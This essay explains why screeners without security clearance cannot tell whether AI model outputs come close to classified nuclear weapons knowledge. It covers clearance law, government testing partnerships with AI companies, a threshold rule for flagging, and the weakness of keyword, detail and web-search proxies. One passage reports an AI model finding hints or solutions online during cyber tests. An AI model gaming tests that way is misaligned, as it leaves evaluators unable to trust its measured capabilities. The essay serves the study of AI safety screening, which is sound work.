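# Why screeners without security clearance cannot recognize AI outputs close to classified hazard knowledge

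## What uncleared screeners do and what they may not know

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, test each new model for dangerous knowledge before releasing it. These tests include checking whether the model could help somebody make a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon. Testers ask the model questions, read its answers (the outputs) and decide which ones are worrying. In much of biology and chemistry, a tester with the right training can judge the answers using published science. With nuclear weapons, a tester without a security clearance often can't, because the facts she would need are classified and the people who know them aren't allowed to tell her.

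A common approach is to split the work. An uncleared screener, who has no legal access to the classified information an output might resemble, reads first and flags whatever looks worrying. She sends flagged outputs to a cleared reviewer, a specialist at a government agency or national laboratory who has the access and subject knowledge to compare them with the secret facts (the reference knowledge). An output is sensitive if the reviewer would judge that it contains classified hazard knowledge or comes close to it. This arrangement spares scarce experts a great deal of reading, but it leaves the first decision to someone who lacks the reference knowledge.

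### Clearances, Restricted Data and classification guides

A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. The United States has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, ranked by how much damage disclosure could do. The Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, grants its own clearances, called L and Q.

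A security clearance does not give its holder access to every file at that level. Under Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, meaning that someone with authority over the information has decided that the person requires it for a particular government task. A Top Secret clearance does not entitle a naval officer to see warhead designs, for example. Similarly, an AI company's new employee with an active clearance may be eligible to see classified files, but an agency still has to decide that testing the company's model justifies giving them access.

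The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has since removed from the category. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, whereas most government secrets are classified by an official's decision.

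Courts have hardly tested the idea. In 1979 the government won a preliminary injunction against a magazine, The Progressive, which wanted to print an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author had worked from open sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and no higher court ruled. How the category applies to text a language model writes appears to be an open question. If it does apply, a screener could be reading Restricted Data, and no one at her workplace could tell her.

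Officials decide whether a statement is classified by checking a classification guide, which lists individual facts with a ruling on each. For example, a guide might list the number of employees at a site as unclassified and the number of guards on the night shift as Secret. The guide is often classified too, because a list of what is secret reveals a lot.

### Three things in the word "cleared"

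The term "cleared expert" combines legal access, reference knowledge, and training in how to apply a classification guide. A clearance provides only the first, and many people who hold one lack the other two. A network administrator at a weapons laboratory may hold a Q clearance and know no weapons physics. He would be about as unable to judge a model's answer about warheads as an uncleared screener, though he would break no rule by reading it if it turned out to be secret.

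A weapons designer who retired ten years ago no longer has access to classified information but still remembers it. Her nondisclosure agreement still binds her, so a company that hired her could not lawfully have her explain which outputs come close to what she remembers. A working physicist may have both access and knowledge and still misjudge what the classification guide covers, because the information it lists as classified differs from what a physicist finds important. DOE treats applying the guides as a separate job. It trains derivative classifiers to apply existing guides to new documents and authorizes them only for subjects they know.

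A reviewer needs all three to be cleared in the full sense. Getting more testers cleared would not fix the screening problem by itself, because a clearance removes the legal obstacle without giving them the knowledge they need.

### One output, from model to reviewer

In an invented case, a company's testers spend a week asking a new model about nuclear subjects and collect 1,000 outputs. One is a two-page answer to a tester who posed as an engineering student writing about the history of a weapons program. The screener who reads it has a physics degree, a search engine and perhaps a page of instructions. She has no classification guide or classified report to compare the answer with, so she relies on open-literature proxies, which are signs visible without classified access, such as the topic or the level of detail.

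If the screener doesn't flag the answer, it goes into storage with 959 others, and no one who could recognize a secret in it ever reads it.

If she flags the answer, it goes with 40 other flagged outputs to a cleared reviewer, who works in a room and on a computer approved for classified material. Unlike her, he can compare the answer with the reference knowledge and the guide. If he finds nothing, the matter ends. If he finds that the answer contains classified information, the company has that information on ordinary computers, which security officers call a spill, and someone has to clean it up.

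The screener learns little from the reviewer's response. A reviewer who replied, "Yes, that one was sensitive, because of the figure in the third paragraph," would confirm a classified fact to someone not authorized to know it. The reviewer can safely send back less specific feedback, such as a count of confirmed flags or general guidance on what to look for, so the screener will probably never find out which details mattered.

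### Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration

The best documented example of this division is at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (May 2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a safety report released with the models, that it runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations internally. It relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. Anthropic does not publish the results, and NNSA gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance to protect sensitive information.

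The same document has only one paragraph on nuclear risk, with no figures, but many pages on biology. Anthropic had groups of 8 to 10 people spend up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic withheld some biological results, but outsiders can still see what it measured and dispute it.

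Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* explains that the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information makes nuclear risks hard for a private company to evaluate alone. Outsourcing alone would not prove that secrecy is the cause, because Anthropic also ran no specific chemical evaluations of its own, which it attributed to prioritizing biology.

NNSA's specialists did the testing in a setting where they could use what they know. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, from November 2024, describes them "red teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to provoke it into dangerous answers, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first time a leading model had been used in a top-secret environment. The system card dates the partnership to February 2024, while Axios reports that testing began in April. These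 dates could both be right if the agreement came first.

In those sessions, the cleared people asked the questions and read the answers themselves, with no uncleared screener in between. But NNSA could review only a small part of what Claude writes. Anthropic also hires workers through data platforms for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and probably few of them hold a clearance. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the two organizations also built a classifier, a program that sorts nuclear-related conversations into worrying and harmless ones. NNSA could not share its classified information with Anthropic, which in turn had to protect its users' data and could not simply hand their conversations to the government. The first reader of users' conversations and of the text these workers check is a person or program without the classified knowledge to compare it against.

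OpenAI brought in nine nuclear and radiological specialists to test its o1 model but excluded classified information from the tests.

Recent system cards give less space to nuclear risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has headings for chemical and biological risk, autonomy and cyber capability, but none for nuclear risk. The weapons category that Anthropic called "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" in 2025 is now "chemical and biological." The next release seems to follow the same pattern, since the blogger thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* covers the card's risk evaluations in the order biology, autonomy, cyber. The seven-point safety overview that opens OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is largely about cyber capability, resistance to misuse and monitoring, and does not mention nuclear weapons. These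 omissions are weak evidence about what anyone tests privately, because NNSA's findings were never public and a card could lack a nuclear heading whether the testing has continued or stopped.

### Where the partnership stands

There is a particular reason to wonder about Anthropic. On February 27, 2026, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk," a label more often applied to firms with suspected ties to hostile governments.

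A week later, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026), in the trade newsletter Exchange Monitor, covered the consequences for nuclear work. An NNSA spokesperson told the newsletter that DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. Agencies had six months, until late August, to phase the technology out. The review did not itself cancel any contracts, and testing a model for danger is arguably different from using it as a tool, but the spokesperson did not make that distinction.

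A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban on September 3, despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Later that month, Anthropic lost its court fight against the label (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). But the White House chief of staff personally approved an exception for the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, according to a New York Times report relayed in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. Anthropic can continue supplying the NSA because its Mythos model runs on the older chips in the agency's classified networks.

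As of early December 2026, it was unclear whether NNSA still evaluated Claude. The work most likely stopped or shrank during the phase-out, but this is a guess based on the orders, and neither party has confirmed it. Anthropic had no nuclear evaluation of its own in 2025, so if NNSA did stop, there may be no one comparing Claude's outputs with reference knowledge.

### Other government testing

Classified testing can also go through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department that examines models before release. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow tests in classified environments, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that companies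 hand over versions with weakened safeguards. A classified environment solves only part of the problem, because someone with the relevant nuclear knowledge still has to take part in the tests.

CAISI was also a civilian body that could tell outsiders what it found. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop publishing its assessments, and the White House had it take down the May announcement. This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, cited in a Wall Street Journal story that also ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally.

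The occasion was Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed that month. It concerns cyberattacks, not nuclear weapons, but it puts outside testers in a similar position. National security agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber capability. A model that meets the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model," and the government then asks its developer for access up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. Participation is voluntary. The administration finished the testing framework by the beginning of August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose results or say who took part. A tester without a clearance therefore cannot look up how close a model comes to the threshold, just as an uncleared nuclear screener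 cannot look up the classified information.

Secrecy at this level also makes the cleared agencies hard to check. Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider who could catch a mistake. She proposes using federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as third-party assessors and leaving the final decision with cleared agencies. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff and do not depend on AI developers for money. Liu acknowledges that the extra assessment would take time and resources.

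## Why closeness to a secret cannot be judged without knowing the secret

To judge whether an output is close to classified knowledge, a reviewer has to compare it with a particular classified fact. A cleared reviewer can do this, but an uncleared screener has only the output, so she cannot tell how close it is, however carefully she reads.

Suppose a model writes two descriptions of the same storage site that differ only in the number of guards on the night shift, which is 12 in one and 19 in the other. The real number is 19, and the classification guide lists it as Secret. A cleared reviewer would pass the first description and stop the second. A screener without clearance can search newspapers and job advertisements, and she might work out that a site of that size has between 10 and 20 guards, but both numbers fit that range. She has no reason to treat the descriptions differently, so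 she can only flag both, flag neither or choose one at random.

A smarter screener would have the same problem, because she would still lack a fact that nobody may tell her. Written instructions based on open knowledge wouldn't help either. The rule "Flag any description that gives a number of guards" would catch the second description, but also every wrong guess the model makes about that number.

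In technical subjects, a screener with a physics degree can still rule out many outputs, because an answer that contradicts basic physics probably isn't close to anything worth protecting. The argument concerns the outputs she cannot rule out with what she knows.

### Why a search engine does not settle it

An answer may be unsafe even if a screener can find every sentence of it in a textbook. Checking whether the content is already public fails as a test of safety in two ways.

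Restricted Data can come from combining public facts. As Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI "Born Secret"?*, the government accepted in the *Progressive* case that the underlying science was public, but objected to the article because it set out concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another." They also describe John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who worked out a weapon design on paper from public information in 1976, after which the government classified his work. Language models combine material from many sources all the time, so a screener who traces each sentence of an output to its source may still miss a secret that lies in the combination.

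Classified facts also sometimes appear in public without a label, and the people who could point them out are not allowed to. The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) bars employees and contractors with access to classified information from doing anything that would help an uncleared person find such information in open publications, or confirm that it is classified or technically accurate. An employee may collect open articles about nuclear weapons, for example, but may not keep a collection of only the articles that contain secrets. Refusing to answer only when the answer is secret can also give something away, so the department suggests a stock reply for the whole subject.

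Searching online for a claim can't establish whether it is classified. Classified facts can appear online, and a claim that doesn't appear there may be wrong, or too dull for anyone to have published.

As an exception to the policy, DOE may tell the person who submitted a document how the review came out. If this extended to unpublished model outputs, which the bulletin does not address, a company could get a yes or no on each output it flagged. I expect agencies would use the exception sparingly, because a screener who submitted the description of the storage site twenty times, with a different number of guards each time, could work out the real number from the replies.

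### The best rule available to her

A little notation makes the argument exact, and it also gives the best policy for someone in the screener's position. Call an output x, and let f(x) stand for everything she can observe about it using open knowledge, such as its topic, its level of detail and whether its figures agree with published ones. Whether x is sensitive depends both on x and on the reference knowledge, which she doesn't have. The most she can hope to know is a probability:

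p = P(sensitive given f(x))

This is the share of sensitive outputs among all the outputs that look like this one to her.

Suppose that missing a sensitive output does harm M, and that a needless flag wastes reviewing time worth C. If she flags the output, her expected loss is (1 − p) × C. If she lets it go, her expected loss is p × M. Flagging is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × C, which happens when p is above a threshold of C / (C + M). If one miss is as bad as 99 needless flags, she should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being sensitive.

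No rule based on f(x) alone can do better on average than the threshold rule. Any such rule must treat all outputs with the same f(x) alike, either giving them all the same answer or flagging each with the same probability. For each group of outputs with the same f(x), the threshold rule already picks the option with the lower expected loss. If the reviewer's time is the limit, the reviewer should start with the group that has the highest p and work down until the week is full.

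Researchers studying collaboration between doctors and algorithms have described the same structure. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) ask whether a human expert can distinguish cases that "look the same" to a predictive algorithm. If she can, she must be using "side information" that the algorithm never received. In *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), the expert sees both X and U while the algorithm sees only X, and no algorithm trained on X can supply what U adds. In AI screening, the uncleared human is in the algorithm's position because she has open knowledge (X) but lacks the reviewer's reference knowledge (U).

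That paper also points out that an expert who predicts much worse than an algorithm overall can still contribute information no algorithm could capture. Similarly, a cleared reviewer might be tired, slow and worse than the screener at following a long technical answer, but still know the one number needed to judge whether the answer is close to the secret. Showing that screeners read better than reviewers would therefore not show that they can do without reviewers.

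Real outputs are never exactly alike, but *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) shows that cases can be indistinguishable without being identical. They count as indistinguishable if every available predictor is only weakly related to the outcome among them. Two answers can differ in length, tone and vocabulary and still be indistinguishable in this sense, if none of those differences has much to do with which one is sensitive.

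The doctors' case is more hopeful in one respect, because a hospital can ask a doctor what she noticed about a patient and try to add it to the algorithm's data. The law may forbid a reviewer from telling a screener what he noticed.

### Ten thousand outputs

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 40 are sensitive. A screener using open knowledge can sort the outputs into three groups but can't see any useful differences within a group.

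| Group | Outputs | Sensitive | Chance that any one is sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks alarming | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 2. On the topic, looks routine | 1,800 | 18 | 1% |
| 3. Off the topic | 8,000 | 2 | 0.025% |

Group 2 is large because nuclear science has many ordinary uses. Anthropic points out that power reactors and weapons rely on the same physics, so most answers on the topic concern homework, energy policy or history. Group 3 contains a couple of sensitive outputs because an answer to an unrelated engineering question can include a fact that is classified in another setting.

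Her sorting is good, since an output in group 1 is 400 times as likely to be sensitive as one in group 3. But she still has to decide which groups to send on. Two numbers describe the result: the detection rate, which is the share of sensitive outputs that she flags, and precision, which is the share of flagged outputs that prove to be sensitive.

| What she flags | Number of flags | Sensitive outputs caught | Detection rate | Precision |
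|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 200 | 20 | 50% | 10% |
| Group 1 and a random half of group 2 | 1,100 | 29 on average | 72.5% | 2.6% |
| Groups 1 and 2 | 2,000 | 38 | 95% | 1.9% |
| Everything | 10,000 | 40 | 100% | 0.4% |

If the screener flags only group 1, she misses half of the sensitive outputs. If she also flags group 2, she catches 95% of them, but the reviewer has ten times as much to read, and 1,962 of his 2,000 outputs are harmless. He reads 100 outputs from group 2 for each sensitive one he finds there. He would have to read 4,000 outputs from group 3 for each of the last two.

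By this threshold, flagging group 1 is worthwhile if a miss is worse than 9 needless flags, flagging group 2 if it is worse than 99, and flagging group 3 if it is worse than 3,999. People who disagree about how much to flag may therefore agree about the outputs and differ only over how bad a miss would be.

Reading group 2 more carefully would not help the screener, because group 2 is what remains after she has used every open sign that helps identify sensitive outputs. Suppose she spends an hour on each output instead of two minutes, and notices that 600 of the 1,800 contain a table of figures. If 6 of those 600 are sensitive, and 12 of the other 1,200, then the chance is 1% with or without a table, and the extra reading has not helped her. If the tables did go along with sensitivity, the split would help, but then the tables would be a new open sign and the 1,800 outputs would not have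 been one group in the first place.

She also cannot discover by herself whether tables matter. She needs a reviewer's verdicts on many outputs with and without tables. A real screener would not know the example's 10%, 1% and 0.025% either. From a count of confirmed flags, she could work out the precision of what she sends, but she would learn nothing about the groups she never sends.

A cleared reviewer with unlimited time could pick out the 40 by reading the same 10,000 texts that she reads.

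### The Nth Country Experiment

A skilled physicist might object that this underrates outsiders, because someone good enough can derive classified facts from published science without a clearance. The US government once tested whether this was possible.

In spring 1964, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon using only open publications. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory wanted to know how hard it would be for another country, the "Nth," to do the same. It expected the work to take one year, but the project took about three. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records, the participants succeeded.

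All three held Q clearances because any design they produced would be classified from the moment they created it. But they had to avoid classified information, so they had no secret knowledge to compare their work with. An informal committee at the laboratory oversaw them, and they could communicate with it only in writing because the organizers worried that a cleared colleague would give something away with "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions."

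Dobson and Selden could tell, to some extent, how close they had come. They wrote in their report that they considered the final design credible without a test, and they were right. They based that belief on calculations, with unclassified help from the laboratory's computers. But they didn't find out whether the design would have worked until after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer there, told them that it would.

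I think this is a real but narrow limit on the argument. An outsider can make progress on whether a design would work by calculating the physics, but how close the design is to what the government keeps secret depends on what is in the government's files. The participants could only guess about that, though they had good grounds for an opinion on the physics. They guessed in an appendix to their report, which discusses "possible security leaks" they thought they had come across at the laboratory and in open publications. The government has withheld the details, so outsiders can't check whether they guessed right.

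The written-only rule is also evidence that people cannot judge closeness to a secret without knowing it. If the participants could have judged their own progress against the classified designs, they would have learned nothing new from a facial reaction.

The experiment also offers little to a company that wants to screen outputs. A screener has thousands of outputs to check and a few minutes for each, whereas the experiment took three person-years of work on a single problem, by the laboratory's count. When someone asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

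DOE's reviewers also withheld the participants' reading list. It contained only public documents, but it would have shown a company which open sources matter most. At the time of the briefings, the only unclassified facts about the experiment were that it used open sources and that it succeeded.

### Classified is not the same as hazardous

Another objection is that screeners' inability to recognize secrets may not matter, because classification is a legal status, while hazard depends on what somebody could do with the information. The two only partly overlap. The night-shift roster of a site that closed decades ago might still be classified Secret even though it is of no use to anybody, and a published laboratory method might be dangerous even though it is legal to print.

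Even people with the right background disagree about particular cases. In 2006 the US government took down an online archive of captured Iraqi documents after nuclear experts told the New York Times that some of them contained sensitive weapons information. Officials had reviewed and cleared these documents for release. Aftergood (2006), in *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*, doubted that the release had done much damage. He accepted that real nuclear secrets remain, but noted that the basics have long been public and that similar alarms had recurred since the 1940s. Cleared reviewers can also withhold too much. The National Security Archive suspects that DOE, in one report on the Nth Country Experiment, withheld material it had already released in another.

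Many specialists now doubt that lack of knowledge is the main obstacle to terrorists building a nuclear weapon. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2025) says that access to nuclear material is generally considered the main bottleneck for non-state groups, because so much information is already public. Experts at workshops it ran in 2025 with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, took a similar view. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) suggests that better protecting nuclear sites and materials may be a better use of effort than concentrating on what AI models can do. Zhang and Henderson, writing from a legal perspective, also wonder whether restricting information is still the right tool if ordinary people will have models that can reconstruct secrets.

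If the sceptics are right, a miss does less harm than it seems to, so M falls and the threshold rises. A company might then reasonably flag group 1 but not group 2. But the screener still can't tell which of the 1,800 outputs are sensitive.

I think the sceptics are largely right about terrorists and less so about states. A government that already has nuclear material, or can make it, has overcome the main obstacle, so knowledge is more useful to it. The Nth Country Experiment examined that case. Frank thought that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, because understanding is much harder to pass on than documents. That is a reason to doubt that any single output would be decisive, but unlike blueprints, a chatbot can also answer follow-up questions.

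A company whose model produces Restricted Data may also have a legal problem, even if the information is useless to a terrorist. Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that courts would hold a model liable for communicating Restricted Data, even if it had assembled the information from public sources. "High" seems too strong to me, since courts have barely tested the doctrine, but a company still can't ignore the legal risk just because the hazard is small.

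Secrecy is also a problem for the proposal to focus on nuclear sites. The Frontier Model Forum presents the security of sites and materials as a way to avoid needing highly classified weapons information. But it notes that much of the critical information about security procedures and weak points at these sites is itself sensitive or classified, and that developers who lack it will struggle to design good tests or decide what counts as a risk. It also worries that a model could infer a facility's layout or vulnerabilities by piecing together public documents. A screener would have to judge whether the inference was correct, which is the same problem as in the example of the 12 and 19 guards.

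### How the problem differs in cyber security, biology and nuclear weapons

The argument applies only where the tester lacks access to what she must compare outputs with. In cyber security, she often doesn't need a secret. OpenAI said in September 2026, before it released its Astra model, that a model would reach its highest level of cyber risk if it could develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model would also reach that level if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish when given only a broad goal. A tester can run an attack against a copy of the target and see whether it works. Outside testers cannot see the threshold in the government's classified cyber benchmark, but they can still measure what a model does.

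Cyber testers can also catch their own mistakes, since they hold the answers. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, for a web-browsing research tool from early 2025, describes puzzles in which the model had to break into a practice system. It solved 29.6% of the hardest set. OpenAI then reviewed the records and threw out attempts in which the model had come across hints or solutions online, which it could recognize only by knowing what the solutions looked like. This cut the score to 17.7%.

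Biology is in between. Much of the hazardous knowledge is in journals, and much of the rest is laboratory skill that people learn by doing the work. That skill can be as hard to find in a library as a secret, but a company can hire someone who has it and is generally free to share it. For the same tool, OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote questions that only people with hands-on experience or contacts in the field would be expected to answer. The tool scored 72% at best, and a consensus of experts scored 80%. For another test, on repairing faulty laboratory procedures, OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer the questions for comparison with the model. Outside groups can take part too. Anthropic credits the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, with contributing to one of the biological tests for the models it released in June 2026.

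Experts and AI companies still disagree about how dangerous particular outputs are. In the spring of 2026, biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies told the New York Times that several of the chatbots had given them alarmingly detailed answers. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, called one exchange chilling and thought the safeguards the company added afterwards were insufficient. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarized the Times story, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Experts also said that an attack would still take a lot of skill.

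The two sides can dispute the hazard because both can read the outputs and know the science. Relman recognized what he was looking at without asking a government. A biologist can still miss things, since governments classify some biodefense work, but biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. The companies' reply would also be weaker in the nuclear case, where a result drawn from public sources can still be classified.

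After more than 100 specialists met in California in April 2026, Herzog, Berke and colleagues wrote in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (2026) that AI companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but that weapons experts are needed to judge when it becomes a concrete risk. This applies to both biological and nuclear risks, but in biology the expert can work in the company's office and explain her reasoning to the screener.

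A company can test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons using only open information, as OpenAI did. A nuclear security fellow at MIT wrote 87 difficult multiple-choice questions on radiological and nuclear subjects, and the research tool got 74% of them right. Because the answer key contained only unclassified information, the score measures how much of the open expert knowledge the model has. A model could score 100% without coming near a secret, or produce one despite a much lower score. OpenAI concluded that the tool could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but added that its assessment was limited because it had used no classified information, and that a full evaluation would need the Department of Energy.

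## The signs screeners use in place of classified knowledge

Classified reports have a marking on each page, but model outputs don't, so a screener has to judge an output by its content. She can check what it is about, how detailed it is, whether a search engine finds the same information and whether it seems correct. Her company can also test the model on public question sets or ask an outside expert how worrying an answer is. People use these open-literature proxies because they are related to sensitivity, but all of them misclassify some outputs.

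No published study appears to compare these signs with cleared reviewers' verdicts. Researchers have instead compared them with uncleared experts' opinions of how dangerous an output is, mostly in biology and chemistry. That is an easier test, because those experts have access to most of the knowledge they need. A sign that predicts hazard poorly there will probably do no better at predicting how close an output is to a nuclear secret.

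### Topic and keywords

The quickest check is by subject. A screener skims outputs for anything about nuclear weapons, or a program searches them for listed words such as "warhead" or the name of a weapons laboratory. This partly works because the law defines Restricted Data by subject, so an answer about French poetry is almost never sensitive.

A keyword list can flag harmless outputs. A pupil's essay on the Manhattan Project, for example, may contain more of the listed words than anything else the screener reads that day. The list also lets sensitive outputs through. An answer about payroll at a security contractor could reveal the number of guards on a night shift without using any listed word.

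Readers who agree on what a text is about can still disagree on what to do with it. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 AI models on the same 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three that kept the same task and changed only the target, from an ordinary human protein to one from a closely controlled organism. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The models that refused most often were not the best at separating risky requests from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 was the best at this and ranked only seventh for refusals.

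The answer key in that test was itself based on topic. A request counted as risky if its target came from an organism on an official list, whether or not the help would have made anyone more dangerous.

In biology and chemistry, screeners can base a topic rule on lists that governments publish. *SciHazard* (2026) takes the hazard level of each substance from sources such as the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. When human experts and a committee of AI models applied the same scoring guide to 360 questions, their ratings agreed at 0.96 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The nearest nuclear equivalent of those lists is the classification guide, which the screener is usually not allowed to read.

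The *SciHazard* ratings also concern questions, which can be far more alarming than the answers they get. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the model directly answered 78 of 120 biological prompts, including 44 that experts had said it definitely should not answer. Yet the experts gave the 78 answers an average risk score of only 4.2 out of 10. A screener who flagged answers by the subject of the question would have sent on many that worried the experts only moderately.

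### Procedural and numerical detail

A more careful screener looks for specifics, such as numbered steps, quantities, units and tables, because secrets are often specific and building something takes more than a general description. An encyclopedic summary of how a weapons program was organized is less likely to contain a classified fact than three pages of figures.

Detail is an unreliable sign that an output is sensitive, because language models produce it very easily. A model can make up figures, and a page of invented figures looks as specific as a page of real ones. Harmless answers are also full of detail, because homework problems need units and safety manuals need steps. A sensitive output can also be very short. If a government tried two published approaches and gave one up, a sentence identifying the abandoned one could reveal more than ten pages of textbook physics.

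*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that allows a rough test of this proxy. In it, 527 non-experts wrote chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans on paper. Some had only the internet, and others could also use an unreleased AI model. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

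The researchers also applied a keyword rule to the conversations with the model. The rule counted a conversation as technical instruction if at least one of the model's responses contained both an instructional word, such as "procedure," and a technical word, such as "gram."

| Area | Plans with technical instruction, by keyword rule | Conversations experts rated expert-level | Material improvement over internet alone |
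|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 97.8% | 69% | No |
| Biological | 96.0% | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 96.0% | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 97.0% | 26% | No |

The keyword rule gave nearly the same result in all four areas, while the experts' scores showed a material improvement in only one. A screener who relied on the rule would have flagged almost everything without learning where the model made a difference.

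The comparison is a little unfair to the rule, because Gupta and colleagues designed it to detect instruction, not danger. One matching response was enough to mark a plan, so a stricter version would have marked fewer. The nuclear exercise was also about smuggling material, so it offers little evidence about weapons design. Still, even the experts' ratings of instructional quality didn't track the improvement in the plans well. The experts rated chemical instruction as highly as radiological, but only the radiological plans got materially better.

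### What a web search finds

Screeners often paste a claim into a search engine. They treat the output as harmless if an ordinary website has the same content, and they worry if they find nothing. The search is a reasonable first check, because text that thousands of sites have reprinted is seldom secret. But classified facts can appear online unlabelled, and combining public facts can produce classified ones.

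*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) bears on how much a screener can learn from a failed search. The researchers tested one model on 1,010 prompts about bacterial threats that an ordinary search could not easily answer. They recorded why the search had fallen short, and 15 experts rated the model's answers.

| Why an ordinary search fell short | Answers that raised at least some safety concern |
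|---|---|
| The information may not be on the web | 22.4% |
| It was probably there but would take a long time to find | 19.0% |
| The search gave an inaccurate answer | 17.3% |
| The question needed further analysis | 16.5% |

The share of worrying answers was only a few percentage points higher when the information might not be public at all, and more than three-quarters of the answers in that group raised no real concern. This suggests that absence from the web is a weak sign of hazard by itself. The test had no prompts that a search could easily answer, so it can't show how safe an output is when a search finds the same information.

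Searching also takes knowledge of the subject. Rein, Hou and colleagues tested this in *GPQA* (2023), a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled non-experts, who had or were working towards doctorates in other fields, could use the whole web apart from AI assistants and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. They got 34% right, while specialists in the subject got about 65%.

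With four options per question, guessing alone would give 25%. The non-experts scored 9 points above that, compared with 40 for the specialists. The questions were written to be hard to search for, so most claims that a screener checks will be easier. But the hard claims matter most to her, and she may fail to find one that any specialist would recognize from a textbook. She may also find a page that seems to match the output but differs in a detail she doesn't know is important.

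AI models have since passed both groups. GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023, already slightly above the non-experts. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) fits a line relating scores on a GPQA subset to scores on a standard programming test for 34 models released by March 2026. On that line, a model that solves 80% of the programming tasks should get about 87% of the science questions right.

A screener can now use such a model to check a claim and get a better answer than she could find herself, which removes much of her disadvantage relative to an uncleared specialist. The model does not help her with a classified fact, because it has no authorized copy of the reference knowledge either. If it did confirm a secret figure, she could not tell whether the figure was right.

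### Apparent technical correctness

A screener with a physics degree can set aside answers that contradict basic physics, and those whose units don't agree, whose steps don't follow or whose figures don't fit published ones.

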